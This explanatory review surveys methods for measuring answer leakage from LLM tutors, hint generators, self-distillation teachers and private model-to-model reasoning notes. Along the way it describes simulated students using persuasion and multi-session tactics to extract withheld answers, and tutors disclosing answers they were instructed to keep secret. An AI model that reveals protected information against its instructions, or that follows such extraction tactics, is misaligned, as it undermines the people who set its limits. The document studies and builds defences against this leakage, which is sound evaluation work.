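Although no hint copied an answer, 105 of the 7,200 gave enough information to work one out, and the text search missed all 105. If the sample is representative, the full set contains about 420 such strategy hints from the large model and about 1,230 from the small one.

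As in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, the judge did not count a useful method as leakage, which lowers the measured leakage rates. In the example, the strategy hint leaves the student little to do except rewrite three powers and compare 5, 8 and 9. The audit counts this hint as clean, although it gives the student most of the reference solution.

The comparison between the two models is also flawed because the large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, judged both models' hints, including its own. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that one model did all the judging. If the large model did not treat a conclusion as a leak when writing a hint, it may also have missed the leak when judging that hint. The small model probably did leak more, as small models did in the experiments of Cupiał and colleagues, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

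### Cohen's kappa when leaks are rare

Tian and colleagues tested the judge's consistency by running it twice on every hint, once with instructions describing a conservative auditor and once with instructions describing an adversarial reviewer looking for subtle leaks. They sent problems on which the two runs disagreed to a third pass, which produced the final counts above.

The two versions agreed on 99.83 percent of the large model's category hints, but their Cohen's kappa was 0, the value expected from chance.

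Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for the amount that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each applied its labels at its usual rate but to randomly chosen hints. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

One version of the judge flagged none of the 1,200 hints and the other flagged two, so they agreed on 1,198, or 99.83 percent. But a judge that never flags anything would agree with the other on 1,198 hints no matter which two the other flagged. Chance agreement is therefore also 99.83 percent, and kappa is zero.

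Both numbers are correct but not very informative. The high agreement mostly reflects how rare leaks are, because two judges that never flag anything would agree on every hint. The kappa of zero comes from a disagreement about two hints, and Tian and colleagues rightly attribute it to the low number of leaks. For the small model's category hints, the two versions agreed on every label, including two leaks, so kappa was 1. A handful of hints therefore accounts for the difference between the worst and best kappa.

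The strategy hints provide a better test because they contain more leaks. On the large model's set, agreement was 97.83 percent and kappa was 0.527. With 1,200 hints, these figures are consistent with both versions flagging about 15 hints and only one of them flagging another 26. Both versions therefore flagged a little more than a third of the hints that at least one flagged. The leak rate could be from about 1.3 to 3.4 percent, depending on how strict the instructions are, and the reported 1.42 percent is close to the bottom of that range.

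When leaks are rare, it is more useful to report how many outputs both judges flagged and how many only one flagged. Even then, agreement between two runs of the same model is weak evidence of accuracy, since both can make the same mistake.

### When only one option is left

In *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) studied feedback that GPT-5 wrote in six styles for each of the 37 answer options of seven multiple-choice biology questions. The feedback was supposed to help pupils find the correct answer without revealing it. The researchers read all 222 texts themselves.

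None of the texts named the correct option, but the researchers judged that 29 of them, or 13 percent, indirectly revealed it. The risk depended on the style of feedback. Of the 29, nine listed concrete steps for revision, nine covered every step of the argument, seven were standard explanations, two were explanations with highlighted keywords, and two were explanations with praise. None came from the feedback that introduced knowledge beyond the question, perhaps because much of it said little about the question itself.

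Matching questions were especially vulnerable. In the researchers' example, pupils match causes with effects. The feedback never gives the number of the correct option, but it explains which causes go with which effects, and only one option fits.

As a simpler invented example of the same problem, suppose a question asks which of insulin and glucagon raises blood sugar and which lowers it, with the possible pairings as options. Feedback such as "insulin makes the liver store glucose, and glucagon has the opposite effect" rules out all but one option. If the stored reference answer is "option 3", the feedback shares no words with it. Comparing the feedback with the full text of option 3 would help somewhat, but a wrong option that mentions the same two hormones would score about as high.

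Furuhashi and colleagues then gave the feedback to 321 Japanese high school students, so it is possible to check whether the leaks helped. They excluded the leaking texts from their main analysis but report pass rates with and without them. The difference implies that students who had answered wrongly chose the correct option on their next attempt in about 51 percent of 218 cases after reading a leaking text, and in 54 percent of 978 cases after reading one of the other texts. Guessing among the remaining options would succeed roughly a quarter of the time.

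The leaking texts were therefore no more helpful on average than the others, although the researchers had judged that they gave the answer away. One explanation is that many students did not make the final inference. Another is that leaks were most common on matching questions, which may have been harder. The students' results show that a text can contain enough information to settle a question and still leave many readers with the wrong answer, so they don't show that the researchers' labels were wrong. A test that relies on readers' success would have missed these leaks.

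### From the teacher into a trained student

So far the teacher has written something that a judge or a string matcher can check. In on-policy self-distillation, the training method that Tian and colleagues studied, the teacher writes nothing. Distillation means training one model to imitate the probabilities that another assigns to each possible next token. Here both start as the same model, and the teacher's only advantage is that it sees the extra context. Each training step works as follows:

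1. The student receives a problem and writes a solution.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the problem and the hidden context, such as the reference solution. It then computes its own next-token probabilities at every point in the student's text.
3. The training program adjusts the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

The student doesn't have access to the hidden context, but some of it can still leak through the teacher's probabilities, which depend on that context. For example, if the student's text has reached "so the answer is", a teacher given the answer 51 will tend to assign "51" a high probability even if the student's reasoning doesn't support it.

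Information theory makes this more precise. The mutual information between two quantities is the average number of bits that one reveals about the other. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero if they are the same. Let q_r be the teacher's next-token probabilities when its reference answer is r, q̄ their average over the possible reference answers, and p the student's probabilities. Then:

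average of KL(q_r ‖ p) = mutual information between the next token and r + KL(q̄ ‖ p)

This kind of training is meant to reduce the left side. If the student cannot determine which reference answer applies, the best it can do is match the average teacher, which makes the last term zero. The mutual information remains because it measures how much the teacher's choice of token reveals about a reference answer that the student is not given.

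Suppose that a student faces many questions that it cannot solve, and that A and B are correct equally often. A teacher that holds the answer gives it a probability of 0.9 and the other option 0.1. A student without the answer does best by giving each option 0.5. Its divergence from the teacher is then

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

which is exactly the mutual information. To get below 0.53, the student must find out which answer applies. It could learn to solve the questions, which is what the developers want. Or it could memorise which answer belongs to each training question, in which case the reference answers have leaked into the student. Training rewards both in the same way, so a falling training loss cannot tell them apart.

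The equation holds only approximately for the experiments of Tian and colleagues, because they cap large individual terms of the divergence. To measure how strongly each kind of hidden context changes the teacher's probabilities, they had the untrained model write solutions to 600 problems, then compared its probabilities on the same text with and without the context. The full solution caused the largest change at all three model sizes. The answer alone caused the smallest change over the first half of the text, but its effect rose more sharply in the last quarter than any other context's. This is consistent with the teacher using the answer mainly when the student's text approaches a conclusion. The evidence is indirect, because the length limit cut off more than 40 percent of the solutions, many of them before they reached an answer.

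Such a divergence is not a leak rate, because a strategy hint also changes the probabilities by making a useful method more likely, as the training intends. Even an empty hint causes some divergence in this set-up, because the teacher's prompt turns on a reasoning mode that the student's prompt turns off. Tian and colleagues therefore included a teacher without a hint as a baseline.

They also tested whether students need a teacher that has the answer. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, taking the best point in training for each.

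| Teacher's context | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 35.9% | 60.3% | 62.1% |
| Full solution | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Answer only | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

For the two larger students, all three types of hint did at least as well as the full solution. The differences are small, but category hints stayed ahead of the full solution when the researchers repeated the training with two other random seeds. Leaked answers probably don't explain this, since the judge found only one among 1,200 category hints. Developers can therefore withhold the answer from the teacher without losing accuracy for larger students. The smallest student did best with the full solution in the main run, but no option was clearly best in the repeated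 runs.

Accuracy on competition problems is a poor test for leakage into the student. Memorising the answers to its training problems would not help the student on different problems, so the leak would not show up in these scores. A more informative test compares training problems with similar unseen ones, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for benchmark copies.

A phrase list can catch a different side effect. A student trained by a teacher whose prompt contains a "reference solution" might begin to write "as the reference solution shows" when its own prompt contains none. This would suggest that the student had picked up the teacher's way of talking about hidden material, and it might lead readers to believe that the student had checked its work against a real solution. But the phrase alone does not disclose a reference answer, and a student that has memorised "51" can write the number without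 using the phrase.

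## Tutors, and answers given away in pieces

Researchers can test a student who has read the tutor's messages instead of analysing the messages themselves. If the student can give the answer, the messages may have revealed it, even if they left out the last step. This test can catch leaks that share no words with the reference answer. But a student may also give the answer because the tutor taught well, or because the student didn't need help.

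### What tutors state and what students reach

In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) recorded both sides of simulated lessons on 240 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The tutor's prompt contained the final answer and an instruction never to reveal it. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played the student. Most of the paper is about students who use elaborate persuasion tactics, but the simplest student is enough to show how the two measures differ.

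Tutor leakage is the share of dialogues in which the tutor states the final answer. Student leakage is the share in which the student states it, although a student who solves a problem hasn't leaked anything in the usual sense. For both, a program searches each message for the answer's digits, and an LLM judge then decides whether each flagged message gives the answer.

| Tutor | Tutor states the answer | Student states the answer |
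|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 61% |

The judge agreed well with two human annotators. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for tutor messages and 0.88 for student messages. However, each figure is based on only 30 examples, and the researchers had revised the judge's instructions until agreement was high.

The tutor rates are low partly because the students usually stated the answer first. A dialogue apparently ends as soon as either side states the answer, so the tutor cannot leak it afterwards. With the 32B tutor, successful students needed 5.8 turns on average, while the tutor's disclosures came after 9.6. In dialogues where the student did not reach the answer, the three tutors stated it about 16, 28 and 36 percent of the time.

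On programming tasks, where the researchers saw no student reach a solution independently, the Qwen2.5-7B tutor gave away a complete working program in 76 percent of dialogues. For these tasks, the detector instead ran the tutor's code against the benchmark's official tests, so it detected a correct program however the tutor had written it.

### Other reasons for a correct answer

The 75 percent can't be read as the share of dialogues in which the tutor gave away enough for the student to infer the answer, because the student's prompt also contained the correct answer. The student had instructions to extract the answer from the tutor without ever stating it, so a student that stated it may have been repeating its own prompt.

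The students probably did solve many of the problems. With the Qwen2.5-7B tutor, their success rate rose from 47 percent on the hardest problems to 78 percent on the easiest, and copying from a prompt shouldn't depend much on difficulty. But this doesn't show that they needed the tutor. The same model played both roles in these dialogues, so the student was as good at arithmetic as the tutor.

One printed dialogue, with a slightly different version of the student, shows how hard it is to assign credit. In the problem, Jim buys a ring for $10,000, buys another for twice as much and sells the first for half its value. The tutor supplies the $20,000 price of the second ring and sets up the addition. The student, which had "25000" in its prompt throughout, brings up the $5,000 from the sale and does the arithmetic to reach $25,000.

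### The same student without the tutor

A proper test starts by removing the answer from the student's prompt. The same student then attempts the same problems without the tutor. It needs as many attempts as in a lesson, because Cupiał and colleagues found that students can improve a lot just by trying again. A further control uses a tutor that has no reference answer.

Suppose that an experiment with 200 problems gave these results (the numbers are invented):

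| Condition | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Student alone, with the same number of attempts | 80 (40%) |
| With a tutor that lacks the reference answer | 120 (60%) |
| With a tutor that has the reference answer | 150 (75%) |

Without controls, the reader-based measure would be 75 percent. The student solves 40 percent alone, so the informed tutor's help adds 35 points. The uninformed tutor, who has no answer to leak, adds 20 points, so only the remaining 15 depend on access to the answer.

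Even those 15 points may not all come from leakage, since a tutor with the answer may also be better at finding mistakes. To check this, the researchers could give the students new problems that need the same method. If the informed tutor's students keep their 15-point advantage, they probably learned the method better, but if the advantage disappears, they probably picked up particular answers.

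The subtraction also needs an error margin. Suppose the informed tutor's students solved 45 problems that the other tutor's students missed, and missed 15 that the others solved. The net gain is 30 problems, or 15 points, with a standard error of

√(45 + 15 − 30²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points. The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 8 to 22 points.

The result also depends on the student. A student that solves 95 percent of the problems alone can reveal leaks on only the remaining 5 percent. A weak student may fail to use a leak that a stronger student would notice. This apparently happened with many of the Japanese pupils who received the biology feedback.

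### Counting intermediate results

Researchers can apply a stricter rule to the text instead of testing a reader. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a leak if a tutor states any part of the final answer, an equivalent form, or a key intermediate result that the student was supposed to derive. For the problem 2 × 12, "20 + 4" is a leak, but repeating something the student has already worked out is not.

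Another dialogue from the arithmetic study shows the difference. Archer catches 8 fish on the first trip, 12 more than that on the second, and 60 percent more on the third than on the second. The student has to find the total. The student works out that the second catch was 20, then asks the tutor for the total. The tutor lists catches of 8, 20 and 32 and asks the student to add them. The student hadn't worked out the 32, so the tutor has already leaked under the stricter rule. Under the final-answer rule, the tutor leaks only in its next message, when it gives the total of 60.

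The stricter rule requires more judgement, but people can apply it consistently. Three annotators labelled 180 tutor messages and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93. This measure corrects for chance agreement, like Cohen's kappa, but works with any number of annotators. Agreement between the LLM judge and the annotators was 0.87. The messages came from only 18 conversations, so they are not independent tests.

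The judge's instructions were even stricter. The judge had to report a leak when in doubt and count hints that leave only one possible next thought, whereas the annotators' rules allow a hint that narrows the scope without giving content. *EduFair-Bench* compares how tutors treat different groups of students and does not report overall leak rates, so its figures don't show how many more leaks are found under the stricter instructions.

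The choice of rule matters most for tutors that rarely state the answer. GPT-5 stated it in fewer than 5 percent of cases, even against the most effective student Zhao and colleagues trained. But it once told the student that the answer was a whole number in a narrow range, such as between 9 and 11. The researchers did not count this as a leak, although 10 is the only possible answer if the range excludes its endpoints.

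### Earlier work on explanations

Researchers who study explanations met the same problem earlier, when they asked whether a model's explanation of its output helps a reader predict that output. An explanation that states the output lets the reader predict it perfectly without explaining anything.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Their reader is another model, called a simulator, which tries to predict the first model's output. They call an explanation leaking if the simulator can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. They then calculate the gain in accuracy from adding the explanation to the question, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two gains with equal weight:

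adjusted score = (average gain, leaking + average gain, non-leaking) / 2

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 35 points on average, while the other 20 raise it by 5 points (these numbers are also invented). The ordinary average gain is 29 points. The adjusted score is 20 because it weights the two groups equally, which gives the leaking explanations half the weight instead of 80%.

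The test used to sort the explanations is also useful for tutoring. A reader who sees the tutor's messages but not the problem can't solve it independently, so a correct answer is better evidence that the messages contained the answer. Someone who reads "add 8, 20 and 32" can give the answer without knowing that the question is about fish. The test fails if the tutor restates the whole problem, and it misses hints that make sense only with the question, such as "choose the second-largest option".

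In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued that existing measures, including the adjusted score, still reward explanations that give away the answer. Their method looks for the words in an explanation that let a small model predict the answer. It then generates altered explanations in which those words point to other answers, and trains the reader to make predictions that don't depend on those words. Their score measures how much information the rest of the explanation adds. In a tutor's message, "so the total is 60" should add little to this score, but an explanation of how to calculate 60 percent more than 20 could still raise it.

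### Why separate scores miss cumulative leaks

So far, each test has covered a single message or dialogue. A student can also piece together an answer from several conversations, none of which reveals it alone.

Suppose a question has four equally likely options, so identifying the correct one takes two bits of information. On Monday the tutor rules out A and B. On Tuesday, in a new conversation, it rules out A and C. Each message on its own leaves two options and so reveals one bit. If a checker allows up to one bit per message, it will pass both messages, but a student who has read both knows that the answer is D.

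Each message may even reveal little about the answer on its own. Suppose the tutor gives an exercise a randomly chosen code, 38, on Monday and says on Tuesday that the answer is the code plus 13. Together, the two messages reveal that the answer is 51.

In terms of mutual information, two messages reveal

I(answer; message 1 and message 2) = I(answer; message 1) + I(answer; message 2 | message 1)

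The last term is the information about the answer that the second message adds for someone who has already read the first. A checker that scores only the second message estimates I(answer; message 2) instead, which is close to zero in the code example. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the missing information is in the first message.

### A record of what each learner has seen

*Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) tested tutors against students who spread their requests over several sessions. Some students asked for one step of a problem per session. Others asked for a complete solution to a practice problem that differed from their homework only in its numbers.

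The researchers' defence is a ledger, a lasting record of what the tutor has shown each learner. It represents each solution as a graph of steps, each with a value and a type of operation. Before the tutor sends a reply, a program works out which steps the learner could now derive. A step is derivable if the tutor has already stated its value, or if the learner has seen its type in a worked solution and can derive its inputs. The program withholds the reply if the learner could derive the final answer, or if the derivable share of the solution exceeds a budget, set at one half in the main tests. Steps the learner has already completed correctly do not count towards the budget.

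In one problem, a bus travels for 3 hours at 54 km per hour and for 2 hours at 41 km per hour, and the fare is 7 cents per kilometre. The steps are 54 × 3 = 162, 41 × 2 = 82, 162 + 82 = 244 and 244 × 7 = 1,708. A learner who asks for the first two results has half of the solution, which is just within the budget. A program using the ledger would then withhold 244. A program that keeps no record between sessions would release 244 in a new session, leaving the learner with one multiplication to do.

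The matching practice problem has speeds of 72 and 35, times of 2 and 4 hours, and a fare of 5 cents. Its solution contains 144, 140, 284 and 1,420. None of these appears in the homework solution, so a search for homework values finds nothing, but the ledger detects that both solutions use the same sequence of operations. The practice solution demonstrates both multiplication and addition, so the learner could derive every step of the homework from it, and the program withholds it.

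Muttineni and colleagues tested two small models as tutors on 60 problems. The leak rate is the share of attempts after which the learner has the final answer. Honest completion is the share of problems finished by simulated learners who weren't trying to extract the answer.

| Measure and tutor | No check | Check each reply for the final answer | Check within each session | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
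| Leaks, one step per session, Qwen2.5-3B | 43% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| Leaks, one step per session, Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| Leaks, practice problem, Qwen2.5-3B | 58% | 58% | 58% | 8% |
| Leaks, practice problem, Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| Honest completion, Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Honest completion, Phi-3.5-mini | 100% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Only the ledger reduced leaks through practice problems. Most of the remaining leaks occurred because the model that turns problems into sequences of operations matched only 82 percent of practice problems to the originals. Phi-3.5-mini's leak rate was 18 percent, equal to the share left unmatched. When Phi-3.5-mini did the matching itself, it matched 57 percent and the leak rate rose to 43 percent.

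Remembering earlier sessions did not help against requests for one step at a time, because the problems had only four steps and checking within each session already stopped most of these attempts. In a simulation with 3,000 problems of four to eight steps and up to twelve sessions per learner, the ledger lowered the leak rate for such requests from 33.8 to 24.6 percent. Cutting the budget from a half to a quarter lowered it further, to 13.6 percent, but also reduced the share of problems that weaker honest learners finished from 94.0 to 85.9 percent.

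Whether a worked practice problem leaks anything is debatable. A tutor without the homework answer could write the same practice solution, so under the definition of leakage used earlier, it reveals the method but not the reference answer. The learners were also scripted, so the leak rates depend on the assumption that someone who has seen the method can apply it.

The 98 percent completion rate also doesn't reflect the harm of withholding worked examples. The simulated honest learners asked for hints and, after two failed hints, for help with a single step, but never for a practice problem. A real pupil might ask for one and would then receive a guiding question instead of a solution. The harm could be large in a course where many exercises have the same structure.

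### Inferring private facts from search queries

Information can also accumulate in messages not meant for the person reading them. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, studied AI agents that answer research questions using a company's private documents and the public web. They gave an adversary model only the agent's web searches and tested whether it could infer what the private documents contain. The secrets are business facts, but the same test would work with an answer key.

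In one example, the agent makes two searches about how much online traffic grew at a company called Lee's Market in 2020. It finds the figure, 15 percent, in a private document. The next part of the task is about something else that was also 15 percent, so the agent puts that number into a new search. No single search connects the company with the figure, but an observer who sees all three can guess that 15 percent was the answer to the earlier question.

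The researchers measured this kind of leakage at three levels:

- Intent leakage occurs when the adversary can work out what the agent is researching.
- Answer leakage occurs when the adversary can answer specific questions about the private documents.
- Full-information leakage occurs when the adversary can state private facts without being given any questions.

Answer leakage is the measure closest to asking a student for the answer after a lesson. The researchers note that it slightly overestimates leakage, because the questions point the adversary to connections it might have missed. Lucky guesses can also inflate it, especially since one correct answer counts the whole task as leaking. If an adversary had a 1 percent chance of guessing each of 20 answers, it would get at least one right in 18 percent of tasks without any leak. Researchers can measure the effect of guessing by giving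 the adversary the searches from an unrelated task and then asking the same questions.

The main measure counts a task as leaking if any of the adversary's answers or claims fully or partly matches a private fact. Agents based on Qwen3-4B-Instruct leaked on 34.0 percent of tasks. Training agents only to complete their tasks increased leakage. Adding a penalty for what their searches revealed, both individually and in combination, reduced the rate to 6.5 percent, while accuracy rose from 48.7 to 58.1 percent.

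### Help that goes beyond what was asked

Some conversations require one side to reveal part of its information. For example, the request "list the top earners" doesn't specify how many people to list or what counts as earnings. A model that has to turn this request into a database query should clarify both points first. In large tests, another model plays the user and provides the clarification. It may have access to information a real user wouldn't, such as details of the reference query, and reveal some of it.

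Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, define leakage in this setting as a difference in success rates:

leakage = success with the actual answering model − success with a perfect answering model

The perfect model reveals only what a real user would. Everything else stays the same, including the models that ask the questions and write the query. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the query is correct in 30 percent of tasks without questions, 55 percent with the perfect model's answers and 65 percent with the actual answers. Clarification then adds 25 points and leakage another 10. Comparing only the runs without questions to those with the actual answers would attribute all 35 points to clarification.

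This definition suits tutoring because a tutor is also supposed to help. The perfect answering model corresponds to a tutor that gives every permitted hint and nothing more. Nobody has such a model, and having people answer every question would be expensive, so Ghoroghchian and colleagues approximate the difference.

They divide the answering model into a matcher, which decides which ambiguities a question addresses, and a responder, which writes the reply. Replacing only the responder with a perfect one gives an estimate of how much of the success depends on replies that reveal too much. They prove that this estimate is off from the true leakage by at most the total variation distance between the dialogues that the actual matcher and a perfect matcher would produce, if both were paired with the perfect responder. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event between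 the two cases. If it is 0.03, the estimate is within 3 percentage points of the true leakage.

The matcher can also leak, by counting a vague question as a match for a specific ambiguity. To test for this, the researchers give the asking model the request from a different task. Its questions should then rarely address the real ambiguities, so most matches the matcher still reports are false.

The difference in success rates can be negative, because an answering model can also withhold information that a real user would give. If it reveals too much in some dialogues and too little in others, the two effects can cancel, so the average leakage can be zero even when there are many individual leaks.

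## Private notes passed between two model roles

Most of the measures in earlier sections come from separate experiments, so their error rates are hard to compare. In *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, published in May 2026, Alexander Boesgaard Lorup tried four measures on one system, with and without a barrier around the protected text.

### A proposer, a verifier and a mask

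The system is a language model with 7 billion parameters that plays two roles. The proposer works on a problem in private notes and then makes a public statement. The verifier reads the statement, writes its own private notes and responds in public. The verifier should check the proposer's claim independently, which is difficult if it can read the proposer's notes and repeat their mistakes. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar division, with separate streams for the user, the system, the model's replies and its thinking, partly to improve security and make models easier to monitor.

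Here, the proposer's notes serve as the reference answer. They may contain errors because the proposer wrote them, but the verifier's output still should not depend on them.

Both roles write into one sequence of tokens, and an attention mask determines which earlier tokens the model can use when it processes each token. The verifier can attend to the public statement in both variants, but it can attend to the proposer's notes only in the unmasked variant. A good measure of leakage should therefore be much higher for the unmasked variant.

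| Measure | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Raw 4-gram overlap | not measured | 84% |
| Corrected n-gram overlap | 64% | 54% |
| Canary repeated | 0% | 0% |
| Counterfactual likelihood | 54.4% | 13.6% |

Lorup leaves out most details of the training, so the two variants may differ in more than the mask.

### Equations that both roles derive

For the first measure, Lorup looked for 4-grams that appear in both the proposer's notes and the verifier's later writing. The 84 percent is apparently the share of traces (recorded exchanges between the roles) with such an overlap. After reading the matches, Lorup attributed most of them to co-derivation.

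Suppose the problem is "Three boxes hold 12 pens each, and 15 pens lie loose. How many pens are there?" The proposer's notes might read "3 times 12 is 36 and 36 plus 15 is 51". A verifier that has never seen those notes might write "Checking, 3 times 12 is 36 and adding 15 gives 51". The two texts share three 4-grams even though nothing has leaked.

The second measure ignores n-grams that already appear in the problem or in earlier public statements, since the verifier could have read them there. In the pens example, if the proposer's public statement is "There are 51 pens", it contains none of the three shared 4-grams, so the verifier still appears to have copied from the notes. The measure often fails to exclude co-derived steps because nobody has stated them publicly.

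The corrected measure gave 64 percent for the unmasked variant and 54 percent for the masked one. If each figure comes from about 100 traces, as in Lorup's other early tests, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. A later run on the masked variant gave 57 percent on what seems to be the same measure.

A better baseline would be the proposer's notes from a separate attempt at the same problem. The verifier never had access to those notes, so any overlap with them must come from the two roles deriving the same steps independently or using common phrases. Only overlap with the actual notes beyond this baseline would suggest a leak. Lorup reports no such comparison.

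### Planted strings

For the third measure, Lorup inserted canaries (random strings or absurd claims) into one role's private notes and checked whether the other role repeated them. The other role never did, even in the unmasked variant, where it could read the notes in full. Lorup's explanation is that models trained to follow instructions often ignore irrelevant nonsense. A verifier checking a sum, for example, doesn't need to write out a random string. Feng and Stiller had more success with canaries because they prompted the model for the secret.

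Canaries in training data can fail in a similar way. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on film reviews or news articles with canaries mixed in, then had it write new texts of the same kind. They tested how well they could identify the canaries used in training from either the model's probabilities or the new texts alone. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen canary from the training data ranks above a randomly chosen one that was left out, so 0.5 is chance.

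For film reviews, detection of unusual canaries had an AUC of 0.999 with access to the model's probabilities, but only 0.620 from the new texts the model wrote. Ordinary reviews used as canaries gave 0.911 from the probabilities and 0.741 from the texts, although they were also shorter. As the researchers made the canaries stranger, detection from the texts fell towards chance, because the model had memorised the strange canaries but rarely wrote anything like them.

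Meeus and colleagues therefore tried canaries that begin like ordinary text and end with unlikely words. On film reviews, 30 ordinary words at the start raised the AUC from 0.673 to 0.760. The gain was less consistent on news articles, where 20 ordinary words raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.716 but 10 lowered it to 0.646.

A comparable canary for the verifier would be a plausible mistake, such as "3 times 12 is 38", which could affect how it checks the sum. Alternatively, *ContextLeak* (2025) asks about the canary directly. It gives the model a canary, such as a random string of 64 hexadecimal digits, and asks whether that exact string is in its hidden context. This can reveal access that the model would never show in ordinary work, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary reply discloses.

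### Swapping the notes

Lorup's fourth measure tests whether the verifier's words are more probable with the proposer's actual notes in the context than with someone else's. It doesn't require the verifier to repeat anything.

If a model gives a token the probability p, the token's negative log-likelihood is −ln p, which is zero if the model was certain of the token and grows as the token becomes less likely. For a continuation T of n tokens after a context C, the mean is

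ℓ(C, T) = −(1/n) × [ln p(t₁ | C) + ln p(t₂ | C, t₁) + … + ln p(tₙ | C, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

The measurement has three steps:

1. Compute ℓ for the verifier's text after the problem, the proposer's notes and the public statement.
2. Replace the notes with notes from another trace. Keep the public statement and the verifier's text exactly as they were, and compute ℓ again.
3. Subtract the first value from the second to get the change, Δ.

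The model only scores existing text here. If Δ is positive, the actual notes made the verifier's text more probable than the replacement notes did. Lorup's influence rate is the share of cases in which Δ exceeds a threshold.

As an invented example, suppose that the verifier wrote "so 51 is right", with one token per word.

| Token | Probability with the actual notes | Probability with the replacement notes |
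|---|---|---|
| so | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 51 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| right | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The mean negative log-likelihood is 0.383 with the actual notes and 0.556 with the replacements, so Δ is 0.173 nats (natural-log units of information) per token. The whole difference comes from "51". If the verifier would have derived 51 from the problem anyway, the probability of "51" would be about the same in both columns and Δ would be close to zero. The measure therefore avoids most false positives from co-derivation.

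The influence rate was 54.4 percent for the unmasked variant and 13.6 percent for the masked one. It separated the variants far more clearly than the other three measures did. The mean changes were small, at 0.068 and 0.022 nats per token, or average increases of about 7 and 2 percent in each token's probability.

The replacement notes usually concern a different problem, which makes Δ hard to interpret. A positive Δ could mean that the actual notes helped the model predict the verifier's text, or that notes about something else made its predictions worse. To test for leakage of an answer, one could keep the notes and change only the answer in them, say from 51 to 57. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar pairs of conversations, which have the same public text but differ in a private fact or rule.

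### The 0.05 threshold

Lorup's definition of the influence rate counts every Δ above zero, but the larger experiment described below uses a threshold of 0.05, and the early results probably do too. In one direction, the early influence rate was 2.0 percent and the mean Δ was 0.011. If only 2 percent of the values had been above zero, they would have had to average at least 0.55 to produce that mean. The larger experiment, with its threshold of 0.05, gave almost the same pair of numbers for one version of the model, 2.3 percent and 0.011.

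Lorup chose 0.05 to exclude small changes that might be noise, but did not calibrate it on cases with a known leak. Because Δ is an average over all the tokens, this threshold can miss a short answer in a long text. Suppose the verifier writes 100 tokens, and the notes raise the probability of its two-digit answer from 1 in 90 to certainty. The total change is ln 90, or about 4.5 nats, which averages 0.045 per token and falls below the threshold. The answer would have come from the notes, yet the case would count as clean. Conversely, a slight effect on the wording of every sentence could exceed the threshold without revealing any answer. Scoring only the tokens that state the answer would fix both problems.

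### Notes of equal length

In the first version of the test, replacing the proposer's notes changed the verifier's probabilities by more than the threshold in 22.2 percent of cases, although the mask blocked the verifier's access to the notes. Lorup noticed that the largest changes often came from replacement notes much longer or shorter than the originals.

The length of the replacement notes matters because the model uses rotary position embeddings, which make attention between two tokens depend on the distance between them. If the replacement notes are 80 tokens longer than the originals, the problem is 80 tokens farther from the verifier's text, which can change the probabilities even if the verifier has no access to the notes. Lorup therefore repeated the test using only replacement notes with the same number of tokens as the originals.

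| Direction, masked variant | Any length | Equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's notes to verifier | 22.2% | 25.3% |
| Verifier's notes to proposer | 5.1% | 2.0% |

With 99 valid traces, these percentages correspond to 22 and 25 cases in the first row and 5 and 2 in the second. The total is 27 out of 198 both times, or the 13.6 percent reported for the masked variant. The correction is sensible, but these results don't show that unequal lengths inflated the overall rate. It is also unclear whether the 54.4 percent for the unmasked variant comes from notes of equal length.

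### How the notes get past the mask

Lorup repeated the length-matched test on three versions of the masked model, saved at different points of one line of training. Each version contributed 2,500 traces, 500 for each of five random seeds, and the experiment produced 13,734 valid comparisons in total.

| Version | Proposer's notes to verifier | Mean Δ | Verifier's notes to proposer | Mean Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
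| 1 | 23.6% | 0.034 | 2.3% | 0.011 |
| 2 | 39.0% | 0.048 | 7.0% | 0.017 |
| 3 | 39.3% | 0.048 | 6.9% | 0.018 |

The proposer's notes had more influence for every version and every seed, but the two directions aren't fully comparable because most traces ended before the proposer spoke again. As a result, in 82 to 95 percent of the reverse comparisons, Lorup had to add a fixed linking text and have the model generate the proposer's next turn.

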